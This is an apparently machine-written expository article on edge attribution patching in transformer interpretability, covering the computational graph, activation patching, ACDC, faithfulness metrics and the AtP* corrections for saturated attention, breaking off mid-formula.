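# Edge attribution patching and the search for minimal circuits in transformer models

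## Transformer circuits and activation patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates how much each internal connection of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, contributes to a given behaviour. Researchers use the estimates to pick out a circuit, a small part of the network that should produce the behaviour on its own. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. EAP appeared in 2023 as a fast substitute for activation patching, an experiment in which a researcher overwrites one internal signal and measures how the output changes. Activation patching relies on a particular way of representing a transformer as a graph.

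### The residual stream and the computational graph

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Between input and output, the model holds one vector per token position and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model on which much of this research began, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

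Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. If $z_0$ is the initial embedding of the tokens and $z_u$ is the output of component $u$, the input to a later component $v$ is

$$x_v = z_0 + \sum_{u \text{ before } v} z_u .$$

The residual stream does no processing of its own. The output of a head in layer 0 stays there unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 11 receives it as directly as it receives the output of layer 10. Heads within the same layer also add to the stream separately. Attention is usually defined as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals a sum of one contribution per head.

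This sum defines the computational graph, whose nodes are the input embedding, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. An edge from $u$ to $v$ represents the term $z_u$ in $x_v$. Since $x_v$ includes the output of every earlier node, every node has an edge to every later node. The sum is exact, but each node's response to it is nonlinear. Layer normalisation rescales the total before the node uses it, so changing one term can alter the effect of all the others. Elhage and colleagues omit layer normalisation from their equations, arguing that it merges into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling.

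An attention head has a query and a key input, which together determine the positions it attends to, and a value input, which determines what it copies from them. All three inputs come from the same sum of earlier nodes' outputs, but an earlier node may matter only for where the head attends, so researchers usually give each input its own set of edges.

With that convention, we can count the edges of GPT-2 small, whose layers are numbered $\ell = 0$ to $11$. The embedding, $12\ell$ heads and $\ell$ MLPs precede layer $\ell$, for a total of $1 + 13\ell$ nodes. Each of the layer's 12 heads receives three edges from each of these nodes, one each for its query, key and value inputs. The layer's MLP receives one edge from each of the same $1 + 13\ell$ nodes and one from each of the layer's 12 heads. The output node receives one edge from every earlier node.

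$$\text{heads: } \sum_{\ell=0}^{11} 36\,(1+13\ell) = 31{,}320$$

$$\text{MLPs: } \sum_{\ell=0}^{11} 13\,(\ell+1) = 1{,}014$$

$$\text{output: } 1 + 144 + 12 = 157$$

The total is 32,491 edges, the figure given in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts 32,923. The difference of 432 is three edges per head, which fits the latter paper's representation of each head as four nodes (query, key, value and output) linked by three edges.

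An edge in this graph covers all token positions at once, so the graph cannot separate what a head does at one position from what it does at another. Conmy and colleagues note that in a small model that completes Python documentation, one head does two different jobs at two positions. Splitting every node by position would separate these jobs but make the experiments much slower.

### One task, two prompts

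The standard example is the indirect object identification (IOI) task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

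The sentence above is the clean input. For the corrupted input, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". Now neither Mary nor John occurs twice, and the model assigns them about equal probability. Everything else stays the same, including the grammar, the shop and the position of each word. Patching can therefore detect only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of corruption affects which parts it can detect. Wang and colleagues replace all three names with unrelated ones, which removes more information. Swapping the roles of Mary and John would instead reverse the correct answer.

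The experimenter also needs a metric, one number that measures the behaviour. For IOI it is usually the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56, which corresponds to about 35 times as much probability on the right name as on the wrong one ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). A component that raises both logits equally leaves the metric unchanged, which is useful because the experimenter is studying how the model selects between the names, not how it predicts that a name comes next.

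Some tasks have many right answers. In the Greater-Than task, the model reads that a war lasted from the year 1741 to the year "17", and any ending from 42 to 99 is correct. Here researchers use the probability difference, which is the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. But probabilities are nonlinear in the logits, so adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the initial probability, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

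The third common metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole output distribution $P$ of the intact model with the distribution $Q$ of the altered one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)} .$$

It is zero when the two agree on every token $t$ and positive otherwise. It doesn't require a list of correct answers, and it penalises changes that improve the model's performance as well as those that harm it, but it is also sensitive to changes that have nothing to do with the task.

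The choice of metric affects patching results. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts. The last token of the subject appeared more important when they measured probability than when they measured logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most where the results differ.

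### Patching a single edge

Take the edge from a node $u$ to a later node $v$. To measure what it contributes, a researcher does the following.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every node's output. Call the output of $u$ in this run $z'_u$.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the metric, along with the clean output $z_u$.
3. Run the clean prompt again. When the computation reaches $v$, subtract $z_u$ from its input and add $z'_u$, so that $v$ receives $x_v + (z'_u - z_u)$. Other nodes downstream of $u$ still receive the clean $z_u$ from it. Let everything after $v$ recompute as usual.
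4. Record the metric and subtract the value from step 2.

The result is the edge's isolated effect. If the logit difference falls from 3.56 to 3.06, the effect is −0.5 and the edge was helping to produce the right answer. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, take the absolute value because an edge that works against the right answer is also part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues found heads that work in each direction by patching the direct route from each head to the output. Corrupting heads 9.9 and 10.0 (layer 9 head 9, and layer 10 head 0), which they called Name Mover Heads, sharply lowered the logit difference. Corrupting 10.7 and 11.10, which they called Negative Name Mover Heads, raised it.

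The experiment can also start from the corrupted prompt, insert the clean $z_u$ into the input of $v$, and measure how far the metric recovers. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and call inserting corrupted activations into a clean run noising. They warn that the two are not symmetric. Suppose a node C works only if its inputs from A and B are both intact. Noising finds both inputs, because corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone has no effect, because B is still corrupt. If instead either input is enough for C, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour, and corrupting A alone has no visible effect. Noising therefore tests whether a signal is necessary when everything else is intact, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient when everything else is corrupt.

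In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found an arrangement in which either of two sets of attention heads is enough. Backup Name Mover Heads have little effect until the regular Name Mover Heads are disabled, then take over much of their function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this kind of compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a component that normally adds 1 to a logit would seem to add only 0.3 when patched alone. Corrupting a component and its backup together can therefore have a far larger effect than the sum of their isolated effects. EAP estimates isolated effects in the noising direction, so it misses this joint effect even where its estimates are accurate.

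### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subgraph that connects a model's input to its output and is proposed to be responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal subgraph that behaves like the whole model on the task. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that much of the literature does not claim to have found the smallest circuit. Minimality also has several definitions that are not equivalent.

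To test a circuit, a researcher patches every edge outside it at once. Let $i_e$ be 1 if edge $e$ is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. Each node $v$ then receives

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\big],$$

where $z_u$ is now the output of $u$ in this same run, which may itself reflect corrupted inputs further back. With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary clean run, and with none it is the corrupted run. A real circuit lies between the two, and with a typical one the vast majority of the edges carry corrupted values. If the metric nevertheless stays near its clean value, the circuit is faithful. Without that property there is little reason to study the circuit at all, since an explanation of it need not hold for the model.

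Because metrics have different ranges, Hanna and colleagues normalise. With $m$ for the circuit's metric, $b$ for the clean model's and $b'$ for the corrupted model's,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'} .$$

Conmy and colleagues wrote out the circuit of Wang and colleagues as 1,041 edges. On their 50 IOI prompts, the full model had a logit difference of 4.11 and the circuit had 3.24. They do not report the logit difference for the corrupted prompts, but those prompts contain neither of the two names, so a value near zero is plausible. If it is 0.10, faithfulness is $(3.24 - 0.10)/(4.11 - 0.10) = 3.14/4.01 \approx 0.78$, so the circuit recovers 78% of the gap between the corrupted and the clean model. With a corrupted value of 1.00, the same circuit would score 0.72. The score also depends on the type of ablation and the method of averaging over prompts.

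The score can exceed 1. A circuit with a logit difference of 4.50 would score 1.10, and an easy way to build one is to leave out the Negative Name Movers. Worse, a circuit that lacks both these heads and half of the helpful ones may score close to 1 because the two omissions cancel. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Because of it, researchers separately ask whether a circuit is complete, meaning that it contains everything the model uses for the task, including components that work against the right answer.

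### ACDC: testing edges one at a time

GPT-2 small has $2^{32{,}491}$ possible subgraphs, so nobody can find the best circuit by trying them all. Conmy and colleagues proposed a greedy search called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). It starts with $H$, the current subgraph, equal to the full graph $G$, and visits the nodes in order from the output back to the input. At each node it tries the incoming edges in turn. It corrupts the candidate edge $e$ along with all the edges it has already removed, runs the model, and removes $e$ for good if

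$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau ,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is the user's choice. Suppose the divergence so far is 0.200 and $\tau$ is 0.010. An edge whose removal brings it to 0.204 goes, and one that brings it to 0.230 stays. The threshold limits each step and not the total, so a hundred removals at 0.004 each would add 0.4 to the divergence.

Conmy and colleagues preferred KL divergence because a search can over-optimise a task metric. When they optimised the logit difference on IOI, they could obtain subgraphs with values above 15, far beyond the full model's 4.11. Even with KL divergence, ACDC recovered negative heads only at very low thresholds. At $\tau = 0.00398$ it kept 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. ACDC's best-known success is on Greater-Than, where it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges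 and recovered all five component types that earlier researchers had found by hand.

ACDC does not restore the edges it removes, so it measures each edge's effect given the earlier removals, not in isolation. This helps when two heads can each do the same job, because ACDC removes the first one it tests and keeps the second, which has become necessary. But which head it keeps depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues saw the order matter in one of their experiments, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC's circuits are sensitive to it more generally.

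ACDC takes about one forward pass per edge. It can take fewer, because it need not examine edges into a node whose outgoing edges have all been removed. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) therefore sums the compute over only the edges that ACDC examines at a given threshold. Conmy and colleagues finished one IOI run in 8 minutes on an A100 GPU without splitting heads into query, key and value, which leaves 11,611 edges by the count above. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

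Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, timed ACDC on the IOI task with GPT-2 small and one H100 GPU. It took 18,783 seconds (a little over five hours) with 200 examples and more than eleven hours with 400. ACDC takes longer on larger models because each pass is slower and the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes (not exponentially, as Syed and colleagues write). CodeLlama-13B, a code model over a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small, has 3,872,820 edges. At the per-edge rate for GPT-2 small with 200 examples, ACDC would need about 26 days to test them, and the slower passes would add to that.

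*PAHQ* (2025) reduces the computation in each pass by mixing 8-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, but its loop still visits the edges one by one. Syed and colleagues removed the loop with EAP, which estimates the isolated effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. In the comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues, EAP took 21 seconds on the same 200 examples, but at equal sparsity its circuit had a KL divergence of 3.47 from the full model, compared with 0.92 for ACDC's.

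## Scoring every edge with one backward pass

ACDC is slow because it reruns the model for every edge. EAP avoids the reruns by taking the gradient of the metric with respect to each node's input and using it to estimate linearly how much patching each edge would change the metric.

### The first-order score

Take the edge from $u$ to $v$ again. Patching it changes the input of $v$ from $x_v$ to $x_v + \delta$, where $\delta = z'_u - z_u$ is the corrupted output of $u$ minus its clean output. Write the metric $M$ as a function of that input, with everything after $v$ recomputing as usual. The exact isolated effect of the edge is then

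$$\Delta_{u \to v} = M(x_v + \delta) - M(x_v).$$

Finding $M(x_v + \delta)$ takes a forward pass. A Taylor expansion approximates it using only the slope of $M$ at the clean input:

$$M(x_v + \delta) = M(x_v) + \delta^{\top} \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v} + \text{terms in } \delta^2 \text{ and higher}.$$

Dropping the higher terms and subtracting $M(x_v)$ leaves the EAP score:

$$s_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \, \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{\text{clean}} .$$

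Each entry of the gradient on the right is the rate at which the metric changes with one coordinate of the input at one token position. The dot product multiplies each rate by the actual change in that coordinate and adds up the results. If the score is negative, corrupting the edge should lower the metric, so the edge supports the right answer. A score can be zero either because the source node has the same output on both prompts or because its output changes only in directions to which the metric is insensitive.

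In the formula, all edges into the same input $x_v$ share one gradient. The input is a plain sum of earlier nodes' outputs, so adding a small vector to one term changes the total by the same amount whichever term it is. Syed and colleagues show in an appendix that the derivative with respect to an edge therefore equals the derivative with respect to the edge's endpoint. For example, the query input of a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 144 incoming edges, which all use the same gradient.

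That gradient must measure only the effect through $v$'s input. The residual stream entering $v$ also feeds every later node, so its ordinary gradient combines the effects through all of them. To isolate $v$, we give it its own copy of the stream, leave the original for every other node, and take the derivative of the metric with respect to the copy. An attention head needs three copies, one each for its query, key and value, so GPT-2 small has $3 \times 144 + 12 + 1 = 445$ receiving inputs. One backward pass computes all 445 gradients. Backpropagation, which developers also use to train networks, works from the output back to the input and computes the derivative of the metric with respect to each intermediate value on the way.

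*How To Do Patching Fast*, a post introducing the AutoCircuit software library, derives the same score in another way. It gives each edge a coefficient $\alpha_e$, set to 0 for the clean value and 1 for the corrupted one, so that $v$ receives $\sum_e [(1-\alpha_e) z_u + \alpha_e z'_u]$. The derivative of $M$ with respect to $\alpha_e$, with all coefficients at 0, equals $s_{u \to v}$. EAP therefore measures how fast the metric changes as one coefficient starts to increase from 0 in an otherwise clean model, and extrapolates that rate to $\alpha_e = 1$.

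### A toy network

A network with three edges is enough to show both the calculation and its error. This one is an illustration and does not come from any experiment. Nodes $u$ and $w$ each output a single number. Both feed a node that squares its input $x = u + w$, and $u$ also has a direct edge to the output, with a weight of 3:

$$M = 3u + x^2, \qquad x = u + w .$$

On the clean input, $u = 1$ and $w = 2$, so $x = 3$ and $M = 12$. On the corrupted input, $u = 0$ and $w = 1.5$, so $x = 1.5$ and $M = 2.25$. The slope of $x^2$ at the clean value is $2x = 6$, and the slope along the direct edge is 3.

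| Edge | Change in source | Gradient at receiver | EAP score | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u \to x$ | −1 | 6 | −6 | −5 |
| $w \to x$ | −0.5 | 6 | −3 | −2.75 |
| $u \to$ output | −1 | 3 | −3 | −3 |

The exact effect of $u \to x$ is found by setting the input of the squaring node to $0 + 2 = 2$ and leaving the direct edge clean. The metric becomes $3 + 4 = 7$, a drop of 5. EAP predicts a drop of 6 because it uses the slope at $x = 3$ for the whole distance, while the real slope falls to 4 at $x = 2$. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) defines the error as the true effect minus the estimate. For a square this is $\delta^2$, so the error is 1 for $u \to x$ and 0.25 for $w \to x$, where the change is half as large. The direct edge has no error because $M$ is linear there.

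The toy network also shows why we need a separate gradient for each receiver. The total derivative of $M$ with respect to $u$ is 9, with 6 coming through the square and 3 through the direct edge. Using 9 to score the edge $u \to x$ would include the direct edge's contribution.

First-order scores always add up. The scores of the two edges into the squaring node sum to −9, which is also the first-order estimate for corrupting the node's whole input. The exact effects of corrupting each edge alone sum to a drop of 7.75, but corrupting both at once gives $x = 1.5$ and $M = 5.25$, a drop of 6.75. Because exact effects don't add up in the same way, even exact scores for single edges would overstate the joint effect of these two by 1.

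### The algorithm and its cost

For one pair of prompts, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every node's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, and subtract each clean output from the corresponding corrupted one.
3. Backpropagate the metric through the clean run and collect the gradient at every receiving input.
4. Arrange the differences from step 2 as the rows of one matrix and the gradients from step 3 as the columns of another, and multiply them. Each entry of the product, summed over token positions, is the score of one edge.

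Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *AtP* that a matrix product suffices because one factor of the score depends only on the sending node and the other only on the receiving node. A program can therefore compute each factor once and then combine them in every pairing. GPT-2 small has 157 senders (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 445 receivers, so the product has 69,865 entries, of which 32,491 are real edges. The program discards the rest, which pair a receiver with a node that does not come before it.

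This last step takes little compute in a small model. Each entry takes 768 multiplications per token, about 54 million in total, while a forward pass through GPT-2 small takes more than 100 million. The dot products take up a larger share of the compute as models grow. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, they already take more compute than obtaining the two sets of factors. Treating every neuron as a node widens the gap much further. The count of "two forward passes and one backward pass" therefore leaves out the dot products, whose number still grows with the number of edges.

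The compute ACDC needs also grows with the number of edges, but it runs a forward pass for each edge rather than the dot product used in edge attribution patching. Syed and colleagues dropped their mistaken remark about exponential growth from the 2024 published version of their paper.

Memory is often the tighter limit. *How To Do Patching Fast* stores the senders' outputs in an array with one vector per sender, prompt and token. In GPT-2 small that is $157 \times 768 = 120{,}576$ numbers per token, or 0.48 megabytes at 32-bit precision. A batch of 32 prompts of 20 tokens each needs about 309 megabytes. GPT-2 XL, with 1,249 senders and vectors of 1,600 numbers, needs 8 megabytes per token. Only the difference between the two runs matters, so a program can subtract the clean outputs in place and keep one array instead of two. The backward pass reaches the receivers layer by layer, so the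 program can also discard each gradient once its dot products are complete.

### Averaging over prompts

Scores from one pair of prompts depend on the particular names and words in it, so researchers average over many pairs. They can average the signed scores and then take the absolute value, or take absolute values before averaging. Suppose one edge scores +0.4 on one pair and −0.4 on another, while a second edge scores −0.1 on both. Averaging the signed scores gives the edges final scores of 0 and 0.1, so the second edge ranks higher. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 0.4 and 0.1, so the first edge ranks higher.

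Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging over prompts, so that opposite effects on different prompts don't hide an important component. They attribute this choice to Syed and colleagues, whose paper does define an absolute score and then take the mean, but the original code seems to differ. AutoCircuit's *Edge attribution patching* documents a function that replicates that code. The function adds up signed scores over prompts and uses the magnitude only to rank the edges. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking which version produced them.

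Signed averaging estimates an edge's mean effect on the metric, so it suits faithfulness tests of the average metric. Absolute averaging keeps edges whose role varies from prompt to prompt, but it turns random estimation errors into positive scores because errors of opposite sign no longer cancel. Both versions sum signed values over token positions, so an edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can still score near zero.

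### From attribution patching to EAP

The idea of ranking components by a first-order expansion is older than circuit research. Kramár and colleagues trace it to papers from 2016 and 2017 on pruning neural networks, which aims to delete parts of a network with little loss of accuracy. *Attribution Patching*, Nanda's write-up of an unfinished project from early 2022 at the AI company Anthropic, introduced it as a substitute for activation patching.

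Nanda mostly scored nodes, and in the denoising direction, using the gradient from the corrupted run and taking the change as the clean activation minus the corrupted one. The direction affects the scores. In the toy network, the slope of the square at the corrupted value is 3 instead of 6. Restoring $u \to x$ scores 3 against an exact effect of 4, so the estimate is too small, whereas the noising estimate was too large. The edge $u \to x$ also ties with the direct edge, which scored half as much as $u \to x$ in the noising direction.

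Attribution patching was attractive because it was fast. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects with two forward passes and one backward pass, which take about as much compute as four forward passes, so it is about 30,000 times faster. In tests on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates matched exact patching well for the outputs of heads and for their queries, keys and values, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP.

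Layer normalisation partly explains why the approximation is worse for a whole residual stream than for a single head's output. It rescales its input to a fixed size, so a small change along the existing vector has no effect, and the gradient in that direction is zero. Replacing a whole residual stream is a large change that also alters the vector's direction, so the local gradient predicts its effect poorly. A single head's output is usually a small part of the total. Nanda therefore expected the approximation to be more reasonable still for a single edge, but to fail for the embeddings, because tokens are discrete and the model need not respond smoothly to points between them.

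In the same post, Nanda gave the edge formula, under the name "direct attribution path patching", and noted that a matrix product can compute it. He applied it to every pair of heads on IOI. The resulting map was sparse, and some of the largest entries matched connections Wang and colleagues had found by hand. For example, head 8.6 received strong input through its value from heads that detect the repeated name, and it affected the Name Mover Heads through their queries. This head is one of the S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. Nanda presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses, to be followed by exact patching of the top candidates.

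Syed, Rager and Conmy turned attribution patching into a complete circuit-finding algorithm. They switched to the noising direction, scored all the edges, and kept the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit. They then tested the result against previously identified circuits.

### Recovering known circuits

Syed and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks. IOI and Greater-Than run on GPT-2 small. Docstring uses a four-layer, attention-only model, which reads a Python function and its partly written documentation and has to supply the name of the next argument. For each task, they treated the circuit found by humans as the correct answer and measured how well each method separated that circuit's edges from the rest.

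They plotted receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. Each value of $k$ gives a point on the curve, which plots the share of the circuit's edges that the method keeps (the true-positive rate) against the share of all other edges that it wrongly keeps (the false-positive rate). For scores like EAP's, the area under the curve is the probability that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

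EAP had the largest area under the curve on IOI and Greater-Than, but ACDC with KL divergence did better on Docstring. EAP used the task metrics throughout because the gradient of the KL divergence is zero at the clean run.

Earlier measurements by Conmy and colleagues help to explain the result. They had compared ACDC with a baseline adapted from a pruning method, which amounts to attribution patching of nodes with absolute values and a normalisation within each layer. It keeps the best nodes and every edge between them. The areas were:

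| Task | ACDC, KL divergence | ACDC, task metric | Node scores, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.821 |

When both methods used the task metric, gradient scores for nodes beat ACDC on the two GPT-2 tasks, where ACDC performed close to chance. ACDC led on those tasks only with KL divergence. Scoring edges instead of nodes was enough to overcome that lead, which is plausible because one of a node's connections can matter while hundreds of others don't.

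A method can have a large area under the ROC curve and still return mostly edges outside the reference circuit, because so few edges belong to it. For IOI, the reference circuit contains 1,041 of 32,923 edges. A method that found 90% of them with a 5% false-positive rate would return 937 correct edges and 1,594 incorrect ones by this standard, so nearly two thirds of its circuit would be wrong.

EAP scores separate circuit edges from other edges well on IOI and Greater-Than, but much less well on Docstring, the task on which ACDC outperformed EAP. On IOI, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.140 inside the manually identified circuit and 0.008 outside it, and only six edges outside the circuit scored beyond ±0.25. The corresponding standard deviations were 0.027 and 0.0022 on Greater-Than, and 0.81 and 0.21 on Docstring. The scores also had the expected signs, averaging −0.09 for edges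 leaving the Name Mover Heads and +0.31 for edges leaving the Negative Name Mover Heads.

Heads earlier in the mechanism received weaker scores. Edges from the S-Inhibition Heads averaged −0.022 (standard deviation 0.046). That is well above the background, but Syed and colleagues used a threshold of 0.077 for their example IOI circuit, and most of these edges must fall below it. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) later confirmed the problem, reporting that attribution patching removes S-Inhibition Heads when the circuit has to be very small. The Name Movers depend on these heads to choose the right name, so a ranking can score well overall and still omit an essential step.

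### Agreement with exact patching

Syed and colleagues also checked how accurately EAP's scores estimate the effects of patching individual edges. They used Docstring, where the model is small enough to patch every edge exactly. The scores matched the exact effects only weakly. Regressing the exact effects on the EAP scores gave a slope of 0.531 and an $R^2$ of 0.27, so the scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects.

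From the slope, they concluded that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are. That reading goes too far. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads:

$$0.531 = r \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{exact}}}{\sigma_{\text{EAP}}}, \qquad r = \sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52,$$

which gives a ratio of about 1.02. The EAP scores and the exact effects were almost equally spread out, so EAP did not double effects across the board. A slope near one half is what a correlation near one half produces when the spreads are equal. Swapping the axes would give a slope of $0.27 / 0.531 \approx 0.51$, and by the same reasoning EAP would seem to halve the effects. What the fit does show is that an edge picked for its high score will tend to have a smaller exact effect, as happens with any noisy measurement.

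EAP still badly overestimated some individual edges. Syed and colleagues examined the highest-scoring edge, which runs into the key input of head 1.4, by moving its signal from the clean to the corrupted value in small steps and recording the metric at each step. The logit difference rose steeply at first but ended only slightly above its starting value. EAP extrapolated linearly from the initial slope, so it predicted a far larger rise. Two other outliers, the edges into the key inputs of heads 3.0 and 3.6, had curves of the same shape. All three edges start at the embeddings, where Nanda had expected the approximation to fail. Syed and colleagues suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is unlike any input the model normally receives.

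The $R^2$ of 0.27 comes from one task on a model without MLPs, and it may be higher or lower for other tasks and models. Exact patching of every edge in GPT-2 small would have taken too much compute to repeat the comparison there.

### How poor estimates can recover a circuit

This rough approximation beats a method built on exact patching largely because a ROC curve depends only on the order of the edges. On IOI, the typical score was about 0.14 inside the circuit and 0.008 outside it, a ratio of about 17, so doubling or halving a typical circuit score still leaves it far above the background. Nanda had made the same point about using attribution patching as a filter, where only the order of the candidates matters.

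ACDC also does not rank edges by their exact isolated effects, because it tests each edge after removing others. EAP outperformed this search procedure on two tasks, but Syed and colleagues included a ranking by exact effects only on Docstring. Their experiment therefore does not show whether EAP would beat exact scores on GPT-2 small.

A method's score also depends on the reference answer. Human-found circuits contain components with small isolated effects, such as the Backup Name Mover Heads, which exact patching tends to miss. Nanda noticed that attribution patching can flag these heads because their response is strongly nonlinear. It cancels out over the full step between the two prompts, but its slope at the starting point is large. Flagging these heads is therefore an error when judged against exact patching but correct when judged against the human circuit. Conmy and colleagues warn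 that the human circuits probably include extraneous edges and omit important ones, so a method can also be marked down for correct choices.

None of this guarantees that the selected circuit is faithful. EAP recovered the human IOI circuit better than ACDC did, but its own circuit was less faithful than ACDC's in the comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues. Hanna and colleagues tested directly whether overlap with a known circuit implies faithfulness and found that it does not always. The circuits they built from exact patching scores sometimes beat those built from gradient estimates, so more accurate scores can help. But *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out that a small error in the isolated effects does not imply that the circuit is faithful when many components change together. The toy network's pair of edges into $x$ is an example.

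When EAP is used as a first pass, the direction of a scoring error matters more than its size. If an edge's score is inflated, exact patching will reveal the error, which takes one extra forward pass. But if an edge with a large effect scores near zero, it never makes the shortlist, so later checks on the shortlist will miss it.

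## Saturated attention, cancelling effects and modified gradients

Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why attribution patching (AtP) scores an important component near zero. Some components feed a saturated attention softmax, whose gradient at the clean input is almost zero. Others have a direct and an indirect effect that nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating one can bring the estimated total close to zero. Their method, AtP\*, corrects both problems and still estimates the effect of patching one component at a time. GIM and RelP, two methods from 2025, modify more of the backward pass, and GIM by design estimates the effect of changing several attention scores together.

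### Saturation and cancellation

An attention head gives every token it can attend to a score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two tokens, the weight on the first depends on the gap $d$ between their scores:

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} .$$

Suppose $d$ is 8 on the clean prompt and corrupting the head's query moves it to −8. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.0003, a drop of 0.999, so the head switches almost completely from one token to the other. But the slope at $d = 8$ is $a(1-a) = 0.000335$. Multiplying this slope by the distance of 16 gives a predicted drop of 0.005, too small by a factor of nearly 190.

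The softmax can also cause overestimates. If $d$ starts at 0, the attention weight is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. The predicted drop from moving $d$ to −8 is then 2, although the weight can fall by at most 0.5. Underestimates do more harm when the scores are used to filter candidates for exact patching. In Pythia 12B, many of the nodes that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights greatly.

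Cancelling effects can make gradient-based scores unreliable even when attention is not saturated. A component affects the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that respond to it. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, because later heads compensate. The total is 0.05, which may still be large compared with the effects of other components. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, it gives −0.9975, and the estimated total shrinks to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. If it understates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0975, almost twice the true value. Scores can therefore be much too low or much too high, and components whose scores are too low drop out of the ranking.

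### The two repairs in AtP\*

AtP\* corrects for saturation by computing the softmax exactly and applying the linear approximation only to what comes after it. The steps for a query are as follows.

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the query.
2. Run the clean prompt, store the keys and the attention weights, and backpropagate the metric as far as those weights.
3. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the weights that the head would have after the patch.
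4. Subtract the clean weights from the patched weights and take the dot product with the gradient from step 2:

$$\hat{I} = (a_{\text{patched}} - a_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{clean}} .$$

In the two-token example, step 3 gives the true drop of 0.999. If the metric rises by 2 per unit of weight on the first token, the estimated effect is −2.00 instead of −0.01.

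Keys take more work, because each key affects the attention weights of every later query. Recomputing the weights separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. However, changing one key alters only one score per query, so the weights on the other tokens stay in the same ratio to one another. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first falls to 0.2, the other two split the remaining 0.8 in the ratio 3 to 2 and become 0.48 and 0.32. With this shortcut, compute grows with the square of the length, as in ordinary attention. The repair for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

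The repair for cancellation, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers. Each time, it sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which leaves only the effect along paths that avoid that layer. With $\hat{I}_\ell$ for the estimate that drops layer $\ell$, the score is

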